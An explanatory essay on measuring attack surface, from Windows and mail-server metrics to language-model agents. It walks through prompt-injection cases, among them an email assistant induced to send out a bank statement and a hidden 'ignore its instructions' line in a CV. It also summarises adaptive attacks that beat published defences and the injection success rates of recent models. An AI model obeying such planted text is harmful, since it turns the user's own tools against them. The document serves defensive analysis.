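# Weighting the attack surface of AI systems by possible damage rather than by possible inputs

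## How the attack surface of ordinary software is measured

The attack surface of a computer system consists of the parts that an adversary can use to enter the system or get data out of it, and so cause damage. Examples include a network port that accepts connections from strangers, a guest account left enabled, and a settings file that outsiders can overwrite. Engineers shrink the attack surface by removing such parts or restricting who can reach them. Since 2003 they have also tried to measure it, mostly to find out whether a new version of a program has a larger attack surface than the old one.

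The idea of an attack surface developed around operating systems and servers. It is relevant to language models because developers now run many of them as agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. The model produces a request for an action, ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, and the model produces the next request. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as reading mail, running code or making a payment. A permission is the agent's right to use a particular tool, credential or piece of data.

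Suppose an assistant handles someone's email and can search the inbox, read messages and send replies. A stranger sends a message with a line buried in it that tells the assistant to find the latest bank statement and mail it to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. If the model follows them, the attacker receives the statement. If the owner had let the assistant write drafts but not send them, the same message and the same failure of the model would only leave an odd draft in a folder. The attacker's route is the same in both cases, because a mailbox has to accept mail from strangers, and only the possible damage differs.

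Software engineers encountered this difference in programs that are much easier to trace than a language model, and they found a way to measure it.

### Howard's count of attack opportunities

The measurement of attack surface began with the question of how much more secure the version of Windows in development was than the one already on sale. Michael Howard, who was helping Microsoft's product groups close off the parts of Windows that attackers could reach, asked a good number of security academics. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) reports that none of them knew how to define the answer.

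Howard settled for counting the features of a product that attackers are likely to target, without knowing whether any of them is flawed. He compared this to banks, which will always attract robbers whether or not they have a flaw a robber can use. He reviewed old Windows vulnerabilities and listed 17 kinds of feature through which attacks had come, including open sockets (the endpoints where a program listens for network traffic), services that start by default, services that run under the powerful SYSTEM account, and files with weak access controls. He gave each kind a weight between 0.1 for a low threat and 1.0 for a severe one, then added up the weighted counts.

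A default installation of Windows 2000 had an attack surface score of 348.9, and one of Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9, about half. Adding Microsoft's web server to Windows Server 2003 raised its score only to 188.8. On the older Windows NT 4, adding the package that contained the web server raised the score from 316.9 to 597.9.

Howard's weights already reflect a judgement about damage. A service that starts by default, runs as SYSTEM and listens to the whole internet ranks far above a weak access control in the Windows registry, partly because a flaw in the service could be disastrous. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, wrote out the weights and added three more kinds of feature to cover scripts and plug-in components in the browser and the mail program. In their version, a service contributes 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator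 rights. A service with both contributes 2.1, about five times as much as one with neither.

They acknowledged that this sum counts sockets and services separately, so a socket that belongs to an administrator's service counts as much as one that belongs to an ordinary service, though an attacker would much rather have the administrator's. They also warned against reading much into the total. A system with many open sockets and no guest accounts could have the same total as one with many guest accounts and no sockets, even though their weak spots are in completely different places.

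Howard himself pointed out that a vendor could also lower the count by putting many functions behind a single entry point, without removing any of them. He hoped engineers would not game the measure this way. With agents, the same problem can arise without anyone intending it, because a tool that runs arbitrary code is listed as one item but can do a great many things.

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University then tried the method on four versions of Linux, three from Red Hat and one from Debian. As they explain in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011), they used public vulnerability bulletins to identify fourteen kinds of feature to count, but could find no systematic way to weight them, since Howard had chosen the Windows weights by his own judgment. They therefore counted the features with equal weights. The result agreed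 with Debian's reputation as the more secure system, but other people can't repeat a method that needs an expert to list the features and weight them.

### Entry points, exit points, channels and untrusted data

The replacement measure is based on how data moves and does not use the history of past attacks. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) observes that many attacks either send data into a system or take data out of it. To do either, an attacker has to connect to the system, invoke some of its code, and send or receive data. Manadhata and colleagues therefore count connections, code and data as the three kinds of resource in the attack surface.

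The pieces of code are called methods, and are roughly the functions of a program. A method that receives data from outside is an entry point, and a method that sends data outside is an exit point. In a web server, the function that reads the configuration file is an entry point, and a function that writes to a log file is an exit point. Entry and exit points can also be indirect. If the function that receives a login passes the details to an authentication module, the function in that module is an indirect entry point, even though no outsider calls it.

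Channels are the means of connecting to a program, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items are data, such as files, cookies and database records, that persist between runs of the program and that both the program and the attacker can access. They let an attacker act indirectly, for example by writing to a file that the program will read later. The stranger's message in the assistant's inbox works the same way.

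Manadhata and Wing later formalized these definitions in a mathematical model in which programs interact through input and output actions. In that model, one system has a larger attack surface than another if it has all of the other's methods, channels and untrusted data items and at least one more. They prove that, other things being equal, every attack possible on the smaller system is also possible on the larger one, which is open to further attacks. This result covers the common case of a new version that only adds features. Programs written by different people can rarely be compared this way, because each has parts that the other lacks, so comparing them requires a numerical measure.

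### Damage potential divided by effort

A plain count of resources would be the obvious number. Manadhata and colleagues reject it as misleading, because it treats all resources alike. A method that runs as root, the Unix account with unlimited rights, is worth more to an attacker than a method that runs as an ordinary user. They weight each resource by a ratio instead:

contribution of a resource = damage potential ÷ effort

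Damage potential is the level of harm an attacker can cause by using the resource in an attack. Effort is the work the attacker must do to acquire the access rights that the resource demands. The measurement of the whole system consists of three sums, which stay separate:

(Σ damage potential ÷ effort over all methods, Σ damage potential ÷ effort over all channels, Σ damage potential ÷ effort over all untrusted data items)

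Neither quantity can be observed directly, so the analyst needs a stand-in for each. The stand-in for a method's damage potential is its privilege, meaning the rights under which its code runs, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the code gains those rights. Howard's *Attack Surface* describes a case from June 2004, in which a flaw in the web viewer of Crystal Reports, a reporting program, let attackers retrieve and delete files on the server. How many files they could reach depended on the account under which the viewer ran. Microsoft's ASP.NET framework ran such code by default under an account with few rights, which let an attacker read files but not delete them. Microsoft had switched to this default before the framework's first release, so it limited the damage from a flaw that was discovered only later. Some damage was still possible. Howard notes that attackers who can read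 the file of stored passwords can copy it and take as long as they need to try to crack it.

Manadhata and colleagues estimate an attacker's effort from the access right that a caller must hold. Anyone on the network can reach code that runs before login, but an attacker needs an account to reach code behind the login, and for some code an administrator's account. They estimate effort for channels and data items in the same way. They estimate damage potential from a channel's protocol and a data item's type, reasoning that a raw network socket will carry any bytes while a remote procedure call restricts them, and that a file can hold executable code while a registry entry cannot.

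Manadhata and Wing divide harm by difficulty instead of reporting them side by side because, they argue, an attacker considers the two together. Someone who gains root can do more damage and can also call every method that requires root, so an attacker may well spend more effort to get it. The ratio works like a comparison of the attacker's benefit with the effort required.

The measure also leaves out the probability that an attack succeeds. The usual estimate of risk multiplies the consequence of each event by its probability and adds up the products. Manadhata and Wing note that their sums have this form, with the ratio as the consequence and the chance that a method contains an exploitable flaw as the probability. Since nobody can estimate that chance well, they set it to 1 for every resource, which assumes that every method has a flaw somebody will eventually find. This assumption looks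 too pessimistic for well-tested C code but more reasonable for a language model that reads text from strangers, because such text is hard to filter.

### Two mail servers worked through

Manadhata and colleagues tried the metric on two open-source IMAP servers, which store people's mail and deliver it to their mail readers. The servers were Cyrus 2.2.10, with about 34,000 lines of relevant C code, and Courier-IMAP 4.0.1, with about 33,000. They found the entry and exit points by looking for functions that call certain standard library routines for input or output, and they marked where in the code the privilege changes or the user logs in. They found the channels and files by running both servers in their default installation and watching what the servers opened.

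They then assigned values to privileges and access rights. Root privilege gets 5, the special cyrus account 4, and an ordinary authenticated user 3. The cyrus account ranks above an ordinary user because it can open everybody's mail. Among access rights, an administrator's get 4, an authenticated user's 3, and anonymous or unauthenticated access 1. The values should reflect proportion as well as order, so a privilege that allows three times the damage should get three times the number.

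| Server | Privilege (value) | Access rights needed (value) | Entry and exit points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | unauthenticated (1) | 40 | 40 × 4/1 = 160.0 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | authenticated user (3) | 35 | 35 × 4/3 = 46.7 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | administrator (4) | 37 | 37 × 4/4 = 37.0 |
| Cyrus | cyrus (4) | anonymous (1) | 35 | 35 × 4/1 = 140.0 |
| **Cyrus, total** | | | **147** | **383.7** |
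| Courier | root (5) | unauthenticated (1) | 56 | 56 × 5/1 = 280.0 |
| Courier | root (5) | authenticated user (3) | 31 | 31 × 5/3 = 51.7 |
| Courier | authenticated user (3) | authenticated user (3) | 142 | 142 × 3/3 = 142.0 |
| **Courier, total** | | | **229** | **473.7** |

All of Cyrus runs under one account, so every entry and exit point has a damage potential of 4 and only the effort varies. The 75 points that an attacker can use without an account of their own contribute 300 of the total of 383.7. The 37 that only an administrator can use contribute just 37, although a flaw in one of them would give an attacker the same privilege.

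Courier scores higher than Cyrus, at 473.7. (Manadhata and colleagues print 522.00, but the terms they list add up to 473.7, and the ranking is the same either way.) More than half of this score comes from 56 entry and exit points that run as root and are open to anyone before login. The 142 that run as an ordinary user add 1 each. A plain count would put Courier more than 50% higher than Cyrus, at 229 against 147. Weighting reduces the gap to less than 25%, because so much of Courier's code runs with limited privileges and can be reached only after login.

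The order reverses on channels, where Courier scores 2.25 and Cyrus 3.25, because Cyrus opens an additional port through which users edit their mail filters. Cyrus is slightly better again on data, at 66.5 against 72.1. Manadhata and colleagues do not add the three figures together. They suggest that someone worried about an intruder gaining higher privileges on the machine should compare the methods figures and choose Cyrus, while someone worried about the number of open channels should choose Courier.

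### How much depends on the weights

Manadhata and colleagues concede that the choice of values is subjective, so they tested how much their results depended on it. The most revealing comparison was between ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two FTP servers (programs for transferring files). They fixed the lowest privilege at 3 and the lowest access right at 1, spaced the higher levels evenly above those, and varied the spacing from 1 to 20.

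With a gap of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access rights, the methods of ProFTPD sum to 349.7 and those of Wu-FTPD to 444.6. Changing the gaps to 17 and 6, respectively, reverses the order without any change to the code, giving ProFTPD 1785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1672.1.

Both gaps changed between those two settings, so comparing them does not show which gap changed the ranking. The rest of the test shows that it was the privilege gap. Whatever the access rights are worth, Wu-FTPD has the larger sum when the privilege gap is 1 or 2, and ProFTPD has the larger sum when it is between 15 and 20. The values given to access rights affect the ranking only between those ranges. The privilege gap matters because part of ProFTPD runs under a special account with access to every file on the server. An ordinary user's account has a damage potential of 3, while the special account has 5 at a gap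 of 2 and 20 at a gap of 17. The ranking therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose control of every file on the server than to lose control of an ordinary user's account, which cannot be determined by reading the code.

The comparison between the mail servers depended less on the chosen values. Courier had the larger sum in almost every setting because it has many more entry and exit points. Manadhata and colleagues recommend a medium spacing between the values for privileges and a medium or wide spacing for access rights, so that both factors affect the result. This does not establish how much damage root can do on a particular machine, which the number was meant to represent.

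### What the survey and the bulletins support

One of the metric's two checks is an email survey of twenty experienced Linux administrators, fifteen of them at universities. Ninety-five per cent agreed that methods belong in the attack surface, the same share agreed on channels, and 85 per cent agreed on data. Ninety per cent accepted privilege as an indicator of a method's damage potential, and between 70 and 85 per cent, depending on the resource, accepted access rights as an indicator of effort. The ratio of damage potential to effort had less support, with 70 per cent agreeing that it indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource and 20 per cent disagreeing.

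The survey was inconclusive on whether a channel's protocol and a data item's type indicate damage potential, with only 45 per cent agreeing in each case. Those who disagreed argued that a socket or a file has no damage potential of its own, since any damage depends entirely on the methods that process the data, and that a cookie is as attractive to an attacker as a file. Manadhata and colleagues accept that it may be best to give all channels and data items the same damage potential of 1. The metric would then distinguish dangerous resources from harmless ones only by privilege. The same objection applies readily to the email assistant, where the harm a message can do depends on what the agent reading it is allowed to do.

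The other check uses 110 security bulletins that Microsoft published between January 2004 and February 2006. Many covered several flaws or several versions of Windows, which made 202 observations. All of them involved a method, 170 involved a channel and 108 involved a data item. A regression tested whether privilege and access rights correlate with the bulletin's severity rating, which runs from Low to Critical. For methods, higher privilege went with higher severity (coefficient 0.948, standard error 0.236), and more demanding access rights went with lower severity (coefficient −0.584, standard error 0.110). For channels and data items, severity also fell as access rights became more demanding.

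This is decent but limited evidence for the stand-ins. Microsoft bases its ratings on the impact on users and the difficulty of exploitation, so the regression compares the metric with other experts' opinions about the same two things. It does not show that attackers succeed more often, or do more harm, against systems with higher sums. It also did not test the ratio, which only the survey supports. Manadhata and colleagues say they have not validated any particular measurement, such as the result for the FTP servers, and they leave the comparison with real attacks to future work.

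Later evidence gives the measurement a little support. Manadhata and Wing looked at security patches for open-source programs, including Firefox and ProFTPD, and found that most lowered the measured attack surface. The Sasser worm exploited a flaw in an interface that anybody could call on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm had no effect there. *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, 2008) adds that Firefox 2.0 contained the same faulty encryption code as Firefox 1.5 but was immune to attacks on it because its developers had reduced the attack surface. The Sasser case shows the benefit of raising the attacker's effort. Crystal Reports is still the better example of reducing damage, because there the attack succeeds but does less damage.

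### Limits of the metric

The measurements are relative. They can rank two versions of one program, or two mail servers, in the same environment. Howard and colleagues had already called it a big mistake to compute one figure for Windows and another for Linux and declare a winner. The figures indicate how easily an attacker could use whatever flaws exist and how far the attacker would get. They don't measure code quality, so a program may have a large attack surface and few flaws, or the reverse.

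Manadhata and colleagues measure possible damage only in technical terms, by the privilege an attacker gains. They leave out what the loss would cost the business, although they say their framework has room for it. A folder of newsletters and a folder of medical records therefore count the same if the same account opens both. The metric also ignores the attacker's skill and resources, as well as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing or power consumption. The totals for the mail and FTP servers are underestimates because no available tool could trace most of the indirect entry points.

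Adding up the ratios creates another difficulty. Manadhata and Wing describe a system with 1000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and another with a single entry point whose ratio is 999. The first system has the larger measurement, but intuitively it is safer. They attribute this to extreme events, whose consequences are far larger than all others, and mention that risk analysts have a separate method for them. They do not expect the problem to arise in practice, since they compare only systems with similar resources and similar ratios. That expectation is fair for two mail servers but much weaker for an agent, which may hold a dozen harmless lookup tools and one that makes payments.

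## Why the inputs to a language model cannot be narrowed

An engineer who wants to make a mail server harder to attack can start by restricting its inputs. The server accepts a short list of commands, each with a fixed form, and rejects everything else. The engineer can put most of the commands behind a login and close any port that nobody needs. These measures work even when a flaw remains in the code, as they did against the Sasser worm.

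Little of this applies to an assistant that reads email. Its owner wants it to handle whatever people write, including an invoice in Polish, a complaint without punctuation and a forwarded thread with replies from six people. No grammar describes the acceptable messages, and a rule strict enough to block every attack would also block most of the mail. If developers cannot narrow what a model reads, they have reason to weight its attack surface by possible damage, because the model's access determines how much damage a successful attack can do. Whether they can narrow it depends partly on how language models work and partly on how often attacks succeed, and the evidence on success rates has changed a good deal since 2025.

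### Instructions and data in one sequence

Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases, which receive commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, a website builds a command by pasting a visitor's text into it, and the visitor types something that the database reads as part of the command. An attacker can expose the whole database this way through a search box. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. Visitors can still type whatever they like, but the database treats their text only as a value, because it has separate places for commands and data.

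A language model has no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether each candidate's CV, included in the prompt, meets the job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the request and the CV as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token, with no separate way of processing instructions. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

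Developers try to separate instructions from outside text by putting markers around that text and by training models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in a document. Both methods make attacks harder, but neither offers the guarantee of a parameterised query, because the markers are tokens in the same sequence and the priority is a learned tendency. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still. A filter can block "ignore previous instructions", but as David C points out, an attacker can reword the request in infinitely many ways.

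David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful, and that they should assume a successful attacker can use every tool the model can call. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

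Recognising instructions perfectly would not solve the problem either, because an agent often needs to follow instructions it finds while working. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user asking an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent opens the issue, finds that it depends on another one, and summarises both, which is what the user would want. A tool's manual also changes what an agent does, since the agent has to learn how to use the tool from it. An attack differs from these cases in who wrote the new instruction and how far it changes the task. A web browser faces a similar problem with scripts, but it usually knows which address a script came from and can confine it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents have poor information about where an instruction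 came from.

These arguments are about what can be guaranteed. A model with no built-in boundary between instructions and data might still tell them apart so reliably that attackers give up, and only testing can show how close developers have come to building such a model.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Most defences against prompt injection appeared to work very well when their inventors tested them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, suspected that the tests were too easy, because they used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the defence. They attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the twelve were meant to stop prompt injection, and a few were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output.

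Some of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Others, such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and if the agent makes the same tool calls, the untrusted text probably caused them.

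The attacks all followed the same loop of proposing a text, scoring what the defended system did with it, keeping the best attempts and revising them. In the search version, a language model wrote new candidates after seeing earlier ones and their scores, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In another, reinforcement learning improved the attacking model itself. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

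Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The reported attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) against MetaSecAlign was 2 per cent, and the search raised it to 96 per cent. StruQ failed in every case tested. On one model, the search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95 per cent of the time with that information.

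The table gives results for two models on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a test set in which agents do office and travel chores. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
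|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the model immune. The search succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of the same cases. On Gemini, PIGuard was the best defence, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. This loss is roughly what one would expect from trying to narrow open text. Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful step as a routine part of the user's own task, which a detector with access only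 to the text can hardly distinguish from a real office rule.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and let the search see how confident each detector was. They wanted to know whether a defence holds at all, and deliberately left aside how hard it is to break. Still, in the cases where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence, which is not much work for a program. On 29 scenarios that both the search and human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one participant succeeded in every one. The study left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack could not have worked against them on most of the chosen tasks.

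### Success rates in 2026

The models in that study are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones heavily to resist injection. The attack success rates that developers publish are hard to compare, because a rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. In a spring 2026 comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how its rates rise with repeated attempts.

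Gray Swan, a security company, ran a large public competition with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also turned attacks from the competition into a fixed benchmark. Anthropic used that benchmark in its July 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5, along with tests in which an automated attacker or professional testers tried to break the model.

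| Test | Model | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, 37 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12,000 in all | 0.5% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Public competition, 37 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 19,600 in all | 8.5% of attempts, all 37 scenarios |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 1, then 15 | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1, then 15 | 3.1%, then 20.0% |
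| Coding, 40 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Coding with added safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | 3.7% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| Web browsing with added safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | none |

*(The coding and browsing rows are for Opus 5 with extended thinking switched on.)*

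Participants in the competition could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. However, they counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and a further condition was met, usually that its final answer did not reveal the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, roughly twice its official rate.

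The benchmark figures, by contrast, understate how vulnerable a model is. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that people devised against earlier models, so a low score shows resistance only to known attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that models with low scores can do much worse against new attacks.

Tests from the autumn of 2026 also found working attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, reports that attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6 per cent of runs according to a judging model, and 15.4 per cent according to a simpler automatic check. One model scored only 3.2 per cent, but its runs hit a spending limit before they finished. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an adaptive attacker limited to 25 queries found working injections in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 2 of 80 for a ready-made attack.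 The adaptive attacker's success rate was far below the rates of 2025, but it also had far fewer queries.

### The objection that training works

There is a good case for relying on training to resist prompt injection. Without added safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded in the browsing test fell from 31.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.7 per cent for Opus 5. With safeguards it fell to zero, which led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside models that learn to resist it. GPT-Red succeeded on 84 per cent of the scenarios in a copy of the Gray Swan competition when it attacked GPT-5.1. OpenAI then used its attacks to train later models, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent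 of GPT-Red's direct injections, which reach the model without being hidden in a file or web page.

In the attack surface metric, training has raised the attacker's effort. If an attack takes ten times as many attempts, the ratio of damage to effort falls to a tenth, even though the agent's permissions haven't changed. Weighting the attack surface by damage alone leaves out this reduction.

Still, the lowest rates come from developers' tests of their own models, and they depend heavily on the attacks in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.05 per cent is against the attacker that OpenAI used in training the model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic measured 3.1 per cent for the same model at the first attempt, about sixty times as much. The two tests use different kinds of attack, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so neither figure is conclusive. Training on more attacks can also make agents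 easier to hijack, that is, to bring under an attacker's instructions, according to research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

A test can find no successful attacks even when the true success rate is above zero. The browsing test included 1,290 attempts in each setting. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent and the attempts were independent, a test of that size would still find no successes more than a quarter of the time. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a clearer example. Anthropic commissioned a test of the automatic safety checks in its coding agent, Claude Code, and the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a single success. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. According to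 Heaton, Rehberger never told the model to do anything harmful, but arranged an ordinary task so that the agent's own reasonable steps led it to run his file. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would have found none. Because the sample is small and the attack was aimed at one product, the result is weak evidence about the average rate, but it does show that a rate of zero on a list of scenarios need not hold outside the list.

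### What a low success rate means over many attempts

How much protection a low rate gives depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent success rate, measured against an adaptive attacker, as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. For any small success rate p, an attacker reaches about 63 per cent after 1/p attempts, which is 500 attempts at 0.2 per cent and 2,000 at 0.05 per cent. Training that cuts the rate to a twentieth therefore means the attacker needs about twenty times as many attempts for the same chance of success,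 which may be a serious obstacle for a person typing messages but a minor one for a program.

The formula is only as accurate as its assumption of independence, which can be checked against the published rates. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and cover a test in which the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards.

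| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
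| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The formula always overestimates, and the error grows with the number of attempts, mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that one scenario in ten gives way on 10 per cent of attempts and the other nine never do. The average rate is 1 per cent, but 100 attempts at each scenario will almost certainly break the one in ten and none of the others. Attempts also resemble each other, and Zorz warns that many successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. The 63 per cent is therefore better read as a rough upper figure for someone who keeps trying similar things on one target.

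Attackers who learn from their early attempts are more likely to succeed in later ones. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, it did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that succeeded. In the public competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. In a conversation, attackers can also see each reply and adjust to it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) covers tests on 15 models in which GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from the low single digits on a single message to nearly 25 per cent over several turns. Amazon's Nova models did better over several turns, so a single-attempt rate does not reliably show which model is safer.

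Anthropic points out that real attackers get fewer tries than its tests allow, partly because the defender may notice a run of failed attempts. Attackers can avoid some of this detection by practising elsewhere. GPT-Red practised in simulation before it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine, including cutting a price to 50 cents. Attacks also carry over between models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and reran them on the other models. The attacks succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every one.

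An attacker who does not care which victim is compromised does not need to try any of them more than once. A text on a public web page may reach 10,000 agents. If the attack succeeds in 1 per cent of those readings on average, the attacker can expect 100 successes, whether or not the readings are independent. Dependence changes how much the number of successes varies. A single text may work on a great many agents or on none, but posting another takes little effort.

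An attack success rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt is probably low enough if an outsider can reach an agent only a few times, failed attempts raise an alarm, and the worst result is a misfiled message that the owner can put back. The same rate is much more dangerous for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages a day and can make payments, so the success rate alone is not enough to judge the risk.

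### Where inputs can be narrowed

The premise does not apply to agents that never read open text from strangers. An agent that works only on spreadsheets its owner made gives outsiders no way to insert an injection. Such agents are rarer than they seem, because folders fill up with downloads, attachments and documents from other people. An agent that reads its owner's files also reads strangers' text if those files include a supplier's invoice.

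Developers can also narrow what passes from one part of a system to the next. Suppose a model reads each incoming message, and ordinary software accepts only one of five labels from it, such as "complaint" or "invoice", and discards anything else. A second agent, which holds the tools, receives the label but never the message. A label from a fixed list, or a number, cannot carry a new instruction, but a free-text summary could, because the first model could copy the attacker's words into it. More elaborate designs for keeping untrusted text away from the agent with the tools build on the same idea. The sender may still get the message filed under the wrong label, just as the candidate with the hidden line in the CV may still get a high score. How much harm a wrong label can do depends on what the second agent does with it, which could range from wasting a clerk's time on a false "complaint"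 to sending out money on a false "refund approved".

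## What a hijacked model can do and how to weigh it

Whether a false "refund approved" message costs money depends on what the agent that receives it can do without asking anyone. The damage an attacker can do after taking over a model completely also depends on what that model can do without approval. It may only be able to write an odd sentence, or it may be able to empty a bank account.

The case for weighting an agent's attack surface by damage is that developers decide what the agent has access to, but can rarely narrow its inputs much and cannot know how often attacks will succeed. An attacker who hijacks the model can make it use any permission it holds, so the harm cannot exceed the agent's effective reach, which is everything the agent can bring about with its permissions, including through other systems. Limits on access still hold after a hijack.

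### What the attacker gains

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls can check whether the agent has permission to make them, but not who wanted them made. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox. A stranger's email makes the agent search for sensitive information, send it back in a reply and delete the stranger's email to hide what happened. Searching, replying and deleting are all part of the agent's job, so the theft may look like ordinary work to anyone monitoring the system.

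David C advises assuming the worst about a hijacked model. Designers can therefore estimate the damage from a prompt injection as the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic because a developer cannot tell in advance which actions the next attack will get the model to take. An attack may achieve less than the rule assumes, since someone who plants text in an email may never see the result, and the model may carry out one request and refuse another. Manadhata and Wing faced similar uncertainty with ordinary code and assumed that every method has an exploitable flaw.

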